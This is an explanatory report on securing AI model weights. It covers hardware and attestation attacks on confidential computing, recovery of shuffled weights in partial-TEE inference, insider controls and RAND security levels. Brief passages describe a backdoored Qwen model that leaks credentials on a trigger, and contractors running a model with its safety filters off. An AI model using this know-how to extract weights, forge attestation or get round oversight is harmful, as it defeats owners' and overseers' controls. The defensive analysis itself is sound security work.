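*P* is the original data, *C* is the ciphertext, *E*_K is encryption with the secret key *K*, and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. The processor calculates *T* from the memory address, so the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses, but writing it to the same address again with the same key produces the same ciphertext. AMD's processors use a similar method with the same property.

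A dictionary is useful only for data with few possible values, so it would be a poor way to read a model's weights. Sixteen bytes hold eight 16-bit weights, and even if each weight had only the 35,000 plausible values in the *BarraCUDA* attack, there would be about 2 × 10³⁶ combinations. Attackers look for cryptographic keys instead, because programs that use a key often fetch values repeatedly from a small table.

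Intel's earlier processors for personal computers had a stronger design. Their version of SGX, a feature that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine, included a value in the encryption that changed with every write. The processor has to store these values. With an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes of data, 1 TB of memory would need 128 GB of counters. The processor would also have to protect the counters, or an attacker could restore an old one along with the old data.

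Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that giving up this protection let Intel raise the maximum encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The larger capacity is essential for AI because NVIDIA's confidential mode needs a protected virtual machine large enough to load the model, and a 140 GB model wouldn't fit in 512 MB.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two research teams published attacks on this encryption in autumn 2025. Both attacks used an interposer between a memory module and its socket, and both worked only on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory.

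The WireTap attack, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used an interposer made from second-hand electronics to record encrypted data and build a dictionary. It extracted a machine's SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, changed the signals instead of just recording them. Its interposer made two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker could use an unprotected address to reach protected data. KU Leuven puts the cost of the device at less than 50 euros. Intel and AMD had already released software fixes for an earlier attack of this kind, including a check for duplicate addresses at startup, but Battering RAM evaded that check.

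### TEE.fail

TEE.fail, disclosed on 28 October 2025, extended the dictionary method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of monitoring a memory bus at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser, a device that records digital signals.

The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. An Intel server needs at least eight memory modules to turn on its confidential-computing features, and the interposer monitors only part of one. The attacker uses the operating system to place the target data on that module and to pause the protected program at the right moments. An outsider would therefore have to get into the building and also compromise the server's software. The data-centre firm in the hospital example already has both kinds of access.

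Chuang and colleagues attacked the Intel program that certifies a machine's attestation reports. To sign a message, the program generates a new secret number *k* and processes it a few bits at a time, fetching a table entry for each group of bits. The attacker builds a dictionary of the encrypted table entries and matches each fetched entry against it, which reveals that group of bits. If the table has 16 entries, for example, each match reveals four bits, so 64 matches reveal a 256-bit number.

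The attacker can then calculate the private key *d* from

*d* = (*sk* − *z*) / *r* mod *n*

Here *r* and *s* are the two parts of the signature, *z* is a hash of the signed message, and *n* is a public constant. Division means finding the number that gives the right product modulo *n*. The attacker knows everything on the right-hand side, so a single signature is enough.

Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a machine that Intel's attestation system rated as fully up to date. With it, they could sign a report claiming that any software was running under Intel's protection, even if the computer had none. They tested this on BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum. A dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

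AMD's newest servers have a feature that hides the ciphertext from the hypervisor, because earlier attacks had read it there. The feature doesn't stop someone from reading the ciphertext on the bus, and Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine too.

### A genuine GPU report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation, which checks both the main processor and the GPU, by forging the main processor's evidence and using a GPU report from a different computer. They did this for two applications, a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model, while both ran without any hardware protection.

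The GPU's report was genuine, and the attack did not break the GPU. The report shows that a real GPU in confidential mode answered the verifier, but not that the GPU belongs to the machine requesting the key. The approved software in the virtual machine is supposed to ensure that it does, and the processor's report is the evidence that this software is running. If an attacker can forge the processor's report, the GPU's report is no longer useful evidence of where the model will run.

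This attack could let an administrator steal a developer's whole model. In NVIDIA's design, the virtual machine receives the decryption key, so if that machine is a fake running on an ordinary server, the administrator can decrypt the model file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which only the accelerator can obtain the key. This design would probably resist the attack better, because a forged processor report would not be enough to obtain the key, but *TEE.fail* did not test it.

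### Whether physical attacks are in scope

Intel and AMD both responded that confidential computing was never meant to stop such attacks. Intel states in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its earlier position that they are out of scope. In its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel had said that AES-XTS offers only limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data, so it declined to register the attacks as vulnerabilities. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. NVIDIA also treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope.

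The chipmakers cover some physical attacks. Memory encryption protects the data if someone removes a memory module and reads it elsewhere. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud* that the chipmakers' exclusion of physical attacks applies to tampering with the hardware while it is running.

Chuang and colleagues accept that the chipmakers stated these limits, but argue that many customers use the technology because they don't trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a server in their own home if it passes attestation. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writes that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". In a comment on the post, Rob Stubbs replied that a processor can hardly protect a whole server from physical attack, which would require tamper-resistant casing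 like that of specialised security modules. Stubbs sees the main benefits as protection from malicious software and proof of what is running.

Intel disclosed the limits of its encryption in technical papers in 2021. But a customer told that the technology keeps data private even from the cloud provider could reasonably assume this includes the provider's technicians. For the hospital's model, the chipmakers' definition matters more than the advertising, because it determines which flaws they will fix.

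### DDRop and stale data

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents an attack that can alter what a DDR5 server reads from memory. The attack uses an interposer whose parts cost $159. It runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and had to slow the memory down. Once it is installed, the attacker can do everything else through software. The team has published the designs.

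DDRop makes the memory module discard selected writes. It corrupts a command and blocks the signal that would report the error, so the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. The old data stays in memory and still decrypts correctly. The processor can't detect that the data is out of date, because the encryption lacks freshness protection.

On Intel's TDX, trusted firmware manages the page tables of each protected virtual machine. When the firmware tries to clear a new table, DDRop discards the writes, and the table keeps entries that the attacker prepared earlier. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address in the server's memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this in two ways:

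- They switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form, and restored the original setting. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, so five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time.
- They started a malicious virtual machine and replaced the record of its startup software with that of a trusted one. Intel's firmware then signed a valid attestation report containing the false record.

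With the false record, an image that copies the owner's model weights to a disk would pass attestation, and the administrator would receive the decryption key. TEE.fail made this possible with a stolen attestation key, which Intel could revoke if it learned of the theft. With DDRop, the machine signs the false report itself, so no attestation key has to leak.

Intel offers an optional mode that adds an integrity tag of about 28 bits to every 64-byte line of memory. A technical paper from Intel (2026) lists what goes into the calculation:

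tag = MAC(key, ciphertext, encrypted address, ownership information)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag computed by a kind of hash that requires a secret key. If someone changes the ciphertext or moves it to another address, the tag no longer matches. Intel recommends the mode that uses these tags against attacks like Battering RAM. But the tag doesn't record when the data was written, so an old ciphertext still matches its old tag. In this mode, DDRop could no longer open another customer's virtual machine, but it could still forge the attacker's own startup record. The mode also takes up memory space that would otherwise be used for error correction, so turning it on reduces reliability somewhat.

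SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attack has a more limited effect on AMD's servers than on Intel's, and that both companies consider it outside their threat models. A software update can't easily prevent the attack.

### Attacks that need no visit to the machine

An operator may not have to open the server. In 2026, researchers published several attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that need only administrative control of the host, which confidential computing is explicitly meant to withstand.

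StackWarp, an attack disclosed in January, used an undocumented control setting to disturb a protected virtual machine while it ran. It could recover a private key from one faulty signature and affected five generations of AMD processors. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that AMD released fixes for most of its server processors in 2025.

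Fabricked, disclosed in April, attacked the startup process, during which AMD's security processor sets up a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The motherboard's firmware, which the operator controls, could redirect writes to this table so that they never arrived, yet the processor reported that the setup had succeeded. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* says the attack worked every time and let the host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD issued firmware updates. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another attack that redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, with similar results.

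Chipmakers accept responsibility for flaws like these, but not for physical attacks. Attestation reports include the firmware version, so a model developer can also have the key service refuse machines that lack the fix. That defence fails if the attacker has the secret from which the processor derives its signing keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract this secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone. Each firmware version has a different signing key, and someone with the secret should be able to calculate the key for a version that the machine isn't running. An outdated machine could then appear up to date.

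### Changing the encryption

The most direct remedy for TEE.fail is to stop using deterministic encryption, so that repeated values no longer produce repeated ciphertexts. This would require new processors, as Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption in existing ones through an update. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

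Software can provide some protection in the meantime. The WireTap team recommends putting enough unpredictable data in every encrypted block, according to SecurityWeek. For example, a program could store 8 bytes of real data and an 8-byte counter in each 16-byte block, and change the counter with every write so that the same value encrypts differently each time. This doubles the memory needed, which is acceptable for a small program that handles keys, but a 140 GB model would need another 140 GB. Since the weights are a poor target for a dictionary anyway, protecting only the keys would be a sensible compromise.

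Adding random data to each block would not stop DDRop, because the attack does not depend on recognising values. To detect stale data, the processor has to track the latest version of each block, which brings back the overhead Intel avoided when it expanded the protected memory.

### Checking where the machine is

Since the physical attacks require someone to open the server, a developer could defend against them by releasing keys only to servers in a secure building. But ordinary attestation identifies the software and the type of processor, not the server's location, so a processor in a guarded data centre produces the same kind of report as one in an attacker's possession.

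The simplest solution is a list of approved processors. Each processor's attestation evidence includes its unique identity, so the key service can refuse any processor that isn't on the list. A report signed with a key stolen from an unlisted machine would fail, because the chipmaker's certificate links the key to that machine. But someone has to keep the list accurate. A technician who replaces a faulty processor must add the new one, and the operator must remove machines it sells, or their next owner could attack them and still pass the check.

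Several newer schemes let an organisation vouch for its own machines. Rezabek and colleagues combine the processor's report with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip whose certificate comes from the data centre. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out Intel's draft format for a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. In Sakurai's scheme, TEE Anchor, any organisation can issue certificates for the processors it manages. The table draws largely on Sakurai's comparison, which favours TEE Anchor.

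| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK keys | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | AMD | Probably not open to other organisations |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The owner | Intel | Built around Intel's own identifiers |
| Data Center Execution Assurance (Rezabek and colleagues) | The data centre, through a TPM | Intel in the prototype | About 300 to 550 milliseconds per TPM report, and a second chip to trust |
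| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, through a shared register | Any with a readable identity | Costly checks, such as physical inspection, and a majority vote |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | Depends on that organisation's physical security |

TEE Anchor added about 5 milliseconds to each check in Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, so speed is not an obstacle. The Arm test used emulated hardware.

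The proof of location must refer to the same machine as the rest of the evidence. Otherwise an attacker could combine a report from a machine at home with a certificate for one in a data centre, much as TEE.fail combined evidence from two computers. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a weakness in attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual encryption of internet connections. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could silently divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented a relay attack. The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. Sakurai argues that checking the processor's identity would help here too, because the diverted connection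 would end at a machine that isn't on the list.

How much proof of location helps depends on which party is distrusted. Suppose a small company offers a chatbot from servers rented in a large cloud provider's data centre. Its customers may trust the cloud provider but not the small company. Proof of location helps them by showing that the company can't get at the hardware. In the hospital example, the developer wants to exclude the data-centre firm, and a certificate showing that the server is in that firm's building would confirm that the firm's technicians can reach it.

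Rezabek and colleagues rely on the argument that a cloud provider caught attacking its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. That is plausible for a large provider with thousands of customers, but less so for a small firm holding a model worth more than its whole business. The argument also barely covers people who act without the company's approval. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and government-compelled access. TEE Anchor explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines, so each of these would defeat it.

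### Protecting only part of a model

Many phones, edge devices and older servers have a protected area on the main processor but no GPU with a confidential mode. The protected area is too small or too slow to run a language model, so designers have tried to split the work. An unprotected GPU does the heavy arithmetic on disguised data, while the protected area keeps the secrets needed to undo the disguise.

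*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) describes an attack that breaks a common version of this approach. The attack works even if the protected area works perfectly, so it needs no interposer, and no improvement in memory encryption would stop it.

In the type of system they attacked, the developer shuffles the rows of the model's weight matrices into a secret order before delivery. Anyone can copy the shuffled weights, but the model gives nonsense unless its intermediate values are shuffled to match. The protected area knows the order and does this shuffling. It also adds random noise *m* to the values *a* before sending them to the GPU. Leaving out the shuffling, the GPU calculates

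(*a* + *m*)*W* = *aW* + *mW*

and the protected area subtracts *mW* to get the correct result, *aW*. The noise is there to hide the order. Without it, an attacker could submit a list containing a single 1 and see where the 1 ended up.

If the noise is new and random each time, the disguise is secure. But the protected area then has to calculate *mW*, which is nearly as much work as the calculation the disguise was meant to avoid. For Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, this took more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over two seconds per token for all 32 layers. Designers therefore prepare a few noise vectors in advance, perhaps ten, and store each vector's product with *W*. For each request, the protected area mixes the stored vectors in random proportions and mixes their products in the same proportions, which takes about 0.23 milliseconds per layer.

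The mixtures look random but always follow the same few patterns. Suppose the lists have three numbers (*x*, *y*, *z*) and there is only one stored noise vector, which always appears as a multiple of (1, 2, 1). An attacker could proceed as follows:

1. Submit (0, 0, 0). The result is pure noise, such as (3, 6, 3), which reveals the pattern.
2. Find calculations that cancel the noise. For any multiple of (1, 2, 1), both 2*x* − *y* and *x* − *z* are zero.
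3. Submit (1, 0, 0). Suppose the result is (4, 9, 4). The two calculations give −1 and 0.
4. Compare this with the possibilities. A 1 in the first position would give 2 and 1, in the second −1 and 0, and in the third 0 and −1. The protected area must have moved the 1 to the second position.

Repeating the last two steps for every position reveals the whole secret order. With ten stored vectors, the attacker needs about a dozen samples of noise to find all the patterns. To recover the larger of the two secret orders in a layer of Llama 3 8B, the attacker then needs 14,336 more queries, one for each position.

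Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer in about six minutes. At that rate, recovering all 32 layers would take a little over three hours and give the attacker an exact copy of the weights. The attack also worked on the dimensions of a model with 405 billion weights. The experiments simulated the protection schemes in software, but the speed measurements came from a real Intel processor with SGX.

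Using more noise vectors would not solve the problem. A protected area with 128 MB of memory can hold at most about 56 per layer, and the attacker needs only one or two more samples than there are vectors. Mixing a random selection of them each time doesn't help either, because every mixture is still made from the same set of vectors.

The same shortcut weakens a defence against tampering. In Soter and TSQP, the protected area hides test questions with known answers among the real data to check that the GPU is calculating correctly. The tests are mixtures of ten stored examples. An attacker who has learned their patterns can recognise each test, answer it correctly and alter the results for real users.

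Using completely new noise for each calculation would stop the attack on the weights, but it made the system far too slow for a chatbot. With a 128-token prompt, the wait for the first token rose from 3.6 seconds to 187 seconds. A GPU with its own confidential mode avoids this tradeoff between security and speed because the whole model can run inside protected hardware, but the developer then depends on the attestation that TEE.fail and DDRop can forge.

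## Controls on administrators, and ownership after a model is copied

Someone controls every technical lock. A chipmaker's staff sign the firmware that a server accepts, and a model developer's staff decide which software may receive the decryption key. In the hospital example, confidential computing moves this power from the data-centre firm to whoever can edit the key service's policy. An intruder who steals that person's login gets the same power. Organisations therefore try to arrange the work so that one dishonest employee or stolen login is not enough to release a model.

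### Dividing control of the key

Separation of duties means giving different steps of a sensitive task to different people. Electronic Design's *Air-Gapped Networks (Part 1)* describes how this works in secure government facilities, on networks with no outside connection. Security engineers and IT administrators change the security settings together, and separate data transfer agents move files. Even the system's owner, usually the unit's commander, must follow procedures that security officials set. An AI developer could similarly have one team build the software that runs the model, another approve it and a third administer the servers.

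Two-person approval goes further, because the system refuses a request until two authorised people have agreed to it. Suppose the developer of the hospital's model runs the key service, and four insiders have some power over the key or the server:

- Anna and Ben are key officers. They can approve changes to the list of software that may receive the key.
- Carol manages the officers' accounts and can reset their logins.
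- Dan is a technician at the data-centre firm. He can start any software on the server but can't approve anything.

To steal the key, someone has to add a malicious program to the list, such as one that writes the key to an ordinary disk. The table shows who could do this.

| Insiders acting together | Single approval | Two-person approval | Two-person approval, including for login resets |
|---|---|---|---|
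| Anna or Ben alone | Yes | No | No |
| Carol alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dan alone | No | No | No |
| Anna and Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carol with Anna or Ben | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dan with Anna or Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carol and Dan | Yes | Yes | No |
| All 15 possible groups | 14 succeed | 10 succeed | 4 succeed |

Carol can get around ordinary two-person approval by herself if she resets both officers' logins and approves the request from each account. The system counts accounts, so it can't detect that one person is using both. If the officers, Anna and Ben, must also approve every reset, no group can get a request approved unless it includes both of them.

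That stricter rule has a practical problem. If Ben loses his login, he can't approve his own reset, and nobody can change the list. The developer needs spare officers, but each one is another person whom an attacker could bribe or hack. If each of *m* officers has an independent chance *q* of being dishonest or hacked in a given year, the chance that at least two of them are is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ − *mq*(1 − *q*)ᵐ⁻¹

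With a *q* of 1% and two officers, the risk is 0.01%, compared with about 2% under single approval. With ten officers, it is about 0.43%, compared with about 9.6%. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the officers aren't fully independent. One fraudulent email could deceive two of them, or a manager could pressure both. An officer who approves every request without reading it adds no protection.

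The software that counts approvals also has an administrator, who may be able to change the count. Secret sharing, a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, enforces the rule mathematically instead. To split a secret *s* among three people so that any two can recover it, the developer chooses a random number *a* and a prime *p* larger than the secret, and gives person *i* the share

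*f*(*i*) = *s* + *ai* mod *p*

The first two people can then calculate *s* = 2*f*(1) − *f*(2) mod *p*. For example, if *s* is 7, *a* is 5 and *p* is 23, the shares are 12, 17 and 22, and 2 × 12 − 17 gives 7. Someone who has only the share 12 learns nothing about *s*, because every possible value of *s* fits that share for some value of *a*.

A key service that restarts servers automatically can't wait for two people each time. The developer can instead split the key that signs changes to the approved list, since staff need that key much less often. Whenever two people combine their shares, the complete signing key still exists on one computer, so that computer needs protection too.

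The table also assumes that attestation works. If Dan used the DDRop attack to make the server sign a false startup record, the service would release the key under its existing rules, without sending Anna and Ben a request they could refuse.

### Expiring logins, tamper-evident logs and limits on outgoing data

Administrators need powerful access only occasionally, so an organisation can issue them logins that expire after a few minutes or hours. An intruder can't use a stolen login after it expires, but 15 minutes is long enough to copy a 140 GB model six times at the rate Jain and colleagues measured. Short-lived logins therefore give much less protection against an intruder who is ready to copy the model immediately than against one who comes back a month later.

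Logs help an organisation find out what an administrator did, provided the administrator can't edit them undetected. A tamper-evident log uses the same kind of calculation as measured boot, in which each new entry changes a running value that depends on all earlier entries.

An administrator who deletes entry 500 from a log of 1,000 entries can hide the deletion by recalculating all the later values, which takes a computer almost no time. The deletion can be detected only if someone else has kept one of the original later values. If the data-centre firm's system sent its latest value to the model's developer every minute, for example, an administrator could rewrite at most the last minute of the log without detection.

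Even a perfect log contains only events that a program recorded, so it may miss an attack through direct memory access or with an antenna beside the server.

A third control limits how much data can leave. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that stolen weights could leave through the main network, the management network or a covert channel. But frontier models take up terabytes, which makes them harder to remove unnoticed. Suppose a service generates 10,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes each, and a separate device limits its outgoing traffic to the resulting 40 kB per second. The table shows how long various items would take to send at that rate.

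| Item | Size | Using all the permitted traffic | Hidden in 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 1 TB | 289 days | 79 years |
| 70-billion-weight model | 140 GB | 41 days | 11 years |
| The same model, compressed to 4 bits per weight | 35 GB | 10 days | 2.8 years |
| Small add-on to a public model | 550 MB | 3.8 hours | 16 days |
| Decryption key | 32 bytes | Under a millisecond | 0.08 seconds |

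The limit therefore protects a large model well but does almost nothing to protect a key. It must also cover the management network and run on equipment that the suspected administrator doesn't control. Because the limit interferes with legitimate work, such as moving a model to another data centre, staff need a way to lift it, and it is sensible to require two people to approve this. A technician could still walk out with a drive, so the files on it must stay encrypted.

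### RAND's Security Level 3

RAND (2024) combined measures like these into five security levels for model weights, each aimed at a more capable kind of attacker than the last. It advised developers to keep all copies on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access, and run programmes to detect insider threats. None of these measures was widely used at the time, although RAND judged that developers could introduce them all within a year.

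In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* set out the middle level in detail. Level 3 is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, but not the best-equipped states. The report proposes 262 controls against 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND estimates that a developer could introduce the controls step by step in six to 12 months.

RAND adapted the controls from *Special Publication 800-53*, a general catalogue that NIST publishes for US government systems. The catalogue covers software, the people who maintain equipment and the rooms that house it, with controls such as separation of duties, two-person authorisation and supervision of maintenance staff. For weights, RAND elsewhere recommends encryption and access that depends on a person's role and privileges. Under such a rule, the technician who replaces a server's drives would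 not be allowed to decrypt them.

Building on an existing catalogue is practical because many security teams and auditors already know it. The main drawback is slower work, since researchers who are used to opening a model's files directly may have to request access, wait for approval and work through a monitored system.

### The Level 5 data centre

Level 5, the highest, is meant to stop attackers with a state's resources. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines it as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. The standard's first version concentrates on facility, hardware and organisational requirements that take a long time to meet and that a developer can't quickly add to a finished building.

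RAND has proposed a secure inference data centre for this level. It would only run trained models, so its designers could leave out the many tools and connections that training requires. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts and joins them with data diodes, which are links that carry data only one way. A simple optical diode has only a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so no software command can reverse it. If a link is one-way only because of a software setting, whoever administers that setting could reverse it.

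Theft is still possible with one-way links, because some data must leave for users to get answers. An outgoing diode could carry weights as easily as text if nothing checked what entered it. The design also requires formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that the protocols between the separated parts follow their specification. To make such proofs practical, RAND wants the hardware to have as few features as possible, each built for its purpose.

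Administrators could not log in from home to fix a fault, because a remote login needs traffic in both directions and a diode allows it in only one. RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for most services. The design would not suit a chatbot that searches the web and receives a new version every few weeks, for example. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says builders could start now with proven technology.

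*AI Security Priorities* (2026) raises the same concern about states, warning that confidential computing was not designed to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store a model's weights and do all the model's calculations internally. The device would have no general-purpose software, and outsiders could use it for little except inference. An administrator could replace a broken module but would have no command for reading its memory. Someone would still have to make the device and load the weights, so the developer would need to control those two steps especially carefully.

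### What laboratories promise

OpenAI and Anthropic may not yet have reached even Level 3. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 on assessments that rated both companies at that level or slightly below. The ratings came from two unnamed people, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says Reuters could not verify the report. However, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said publicly that neither fully meets Level 3.

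Anthropic's August risk report described the company's security as insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced techniques, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level of security.

Anthropic's public commitments had already excluded some of these attackers. The May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy promised robust controls against "basic" insiders under its ASL-3 security standard, but placed sophisticated insiders out of scope. It defined sophisticated insiders as people who have continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Many of the administrators who could carry out the attacks in the earlier sections fit this definition. Anthropic has since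 replaced that version of the policy. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) lists controls against weight theft among the protections for its more capable models and describes the protections for less capable ones as less extensive.

OpenAI's public statements are broader. After the October arrest described below, the company said it had designed its security programme to counter threats ranging from insiders to states, as quoted in Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). It told the *Financial Times* that model security was one of its main priorities and that its layers of protection included AI tools. These statements describe OpenAI's aims, and an outsider can't use them to judge how well the protections work.

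Rosen told the newspaper that stronger security would require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict employees' access. All three could slow the development of new models, so a company that acts alone risks falling behind its competitors. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, argued that laboratories should be "required to do a lot more". A legal requirement would reduce the risk of falling behind, at least among companies under the same law.

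AI agents now hold infrastructure credentials, so human staff are no longer the only administrators to control. Anthropic uses Claude for model training and security work, both with and without human operators.

### Three incidents in 2026

In October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of trying to intercept conversations with a hidden recording device. OpenAI found the device on 30 September in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device* reports that the criminal complaint identified it as a thumb-sized $14 board with a microphone and Wi-Fi.

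OpenAI said it had no indications that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. A microphone could have recorded an explanation of how OpenAI trains its models, but not the weights, which are too large to read aloud. RAND has a separate framework for protecting such knowledge, which covers 44 attack routes. It considers this knowledge harder to protect than weights because it is spread among many people and places.

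Daily Pakistan reports that OpenAI restricted the engineer's access in stages and coordinated the dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. Cutting off all access at once would have been safer for the company's systems but might have warned the suspect.

An intruder got into Anthropic's business systems in the same month, again with no known loss of weights. Separating business systems from the servers that store models limits what such an intruder can reach.

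An earlier incident at Anthropic involved people with legitimate but limited access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which lets a program send requests to a model, and used it to run models outside their assigned work. This access was available for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests.

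Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it in April, but learned about it from an outside tip. Nobody took weights, and an API key would not normally let anyone take them. The contractors needed only to send requests on a route without filters, so controls on copying the weights would not have stopped them.

### What an owner keeps after a copy is out

An owner whose model has been stolen still has legal rights. Trade-secret law can protect confidential technology, and a contract can forbid a customer or data-centre firm to copy it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes a 2024 case in which prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with four counts of trade-secret theft over AI files. The accused lived in California, within reach of a US court. The law is much less useful against a foreign intelligence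 service or an anonymous person who has posted the file online. Courts can punish a thief and stop a company from selling the model, but they can't delete copies that nobody can find.

An owner who can obtain the suspect file may also be able to prove where it came from. Comparing the weights is usually enough, because a lightly retrained copy stays much closer to the original than a separately trained model would be. The comparison is weaker evidence if both models could have started from the same public model. A dated signature on the original file helps show who had the weights first.

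If the suspected thief only offers the model through a website, the owner can compare answers instead. Suppose the owner had trained the model to give unusual answers to 20 secret questions, and an unrelated model would match each answer by chance 1% of the time. The chance of it matching all 20 is 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the thief's further training had removed five of the answers, the chance of an unrelated model matching any 15 of the 20 would be about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁶. Such evidence could help in court, but it doesn't affect what the copy can do.

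The owner loses three practical powers over the copy:

- **Revoking it.** A key service can refuse to release the key again, but decrypted weights no longer need one.
- **Updating it.** If the developer finds that the model gives dangerous medical advice, it can correct the version on its own servers for every user at once. The copy stays as it was unless its holder chooses to install the correction.
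- **Monitoring it.** The developer can't see how the holder uses the copy.

Developers who publish their weights give up the same powers deliberately. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a fix to an open-weight model works only if the people running the model adopt it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes publication as irreversible for this reason.

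In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper on managing open-weight models. It warns that once other organisations have the weights, safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the paper advises companies that run these models to supply their own input filters, output checks, access restrictions and human oversight. An honest company may well follow this advice, but someone who stole a model to misuse it has no reason to.

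The paper also warns that someone may alter and redistribute a model before a company receives it. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the altered model ran inside a coding tool and received its trigger, it leaked a project's credentials. A similar copy could circulate under the original developer's name, and the developer could do little except publish signatures that let careful users recognise the genuine file.

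Theft of a model can be more dangerous than deliberate publication. A developer that plans to publish knows that its filters and monitoring won't accompany the weights, and can test the model without them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that open-weight models need a different margin of safety for this reason. A developer that expects to keep its model private may rely on filters for protection that the weights alone don't provide. It may also be unaware of the theft and so unable to warn anyone.

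The harm added by stealing a model depends on how capable public models already are. In August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. A thief who wanted only the abilities covered by that test would have gained little from the closed model. This result applies to one test and to models that are now more than a year old. A thief would gain much more from a model far ahead of any public one.

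Some protections remain in a copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) classifies safeguards by stage, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. If a developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data, neither the model nor its copies will have learned it. The holder of a copy can try to fill this gap with further training, but that requires suitable data and is harder than removing a refusal.

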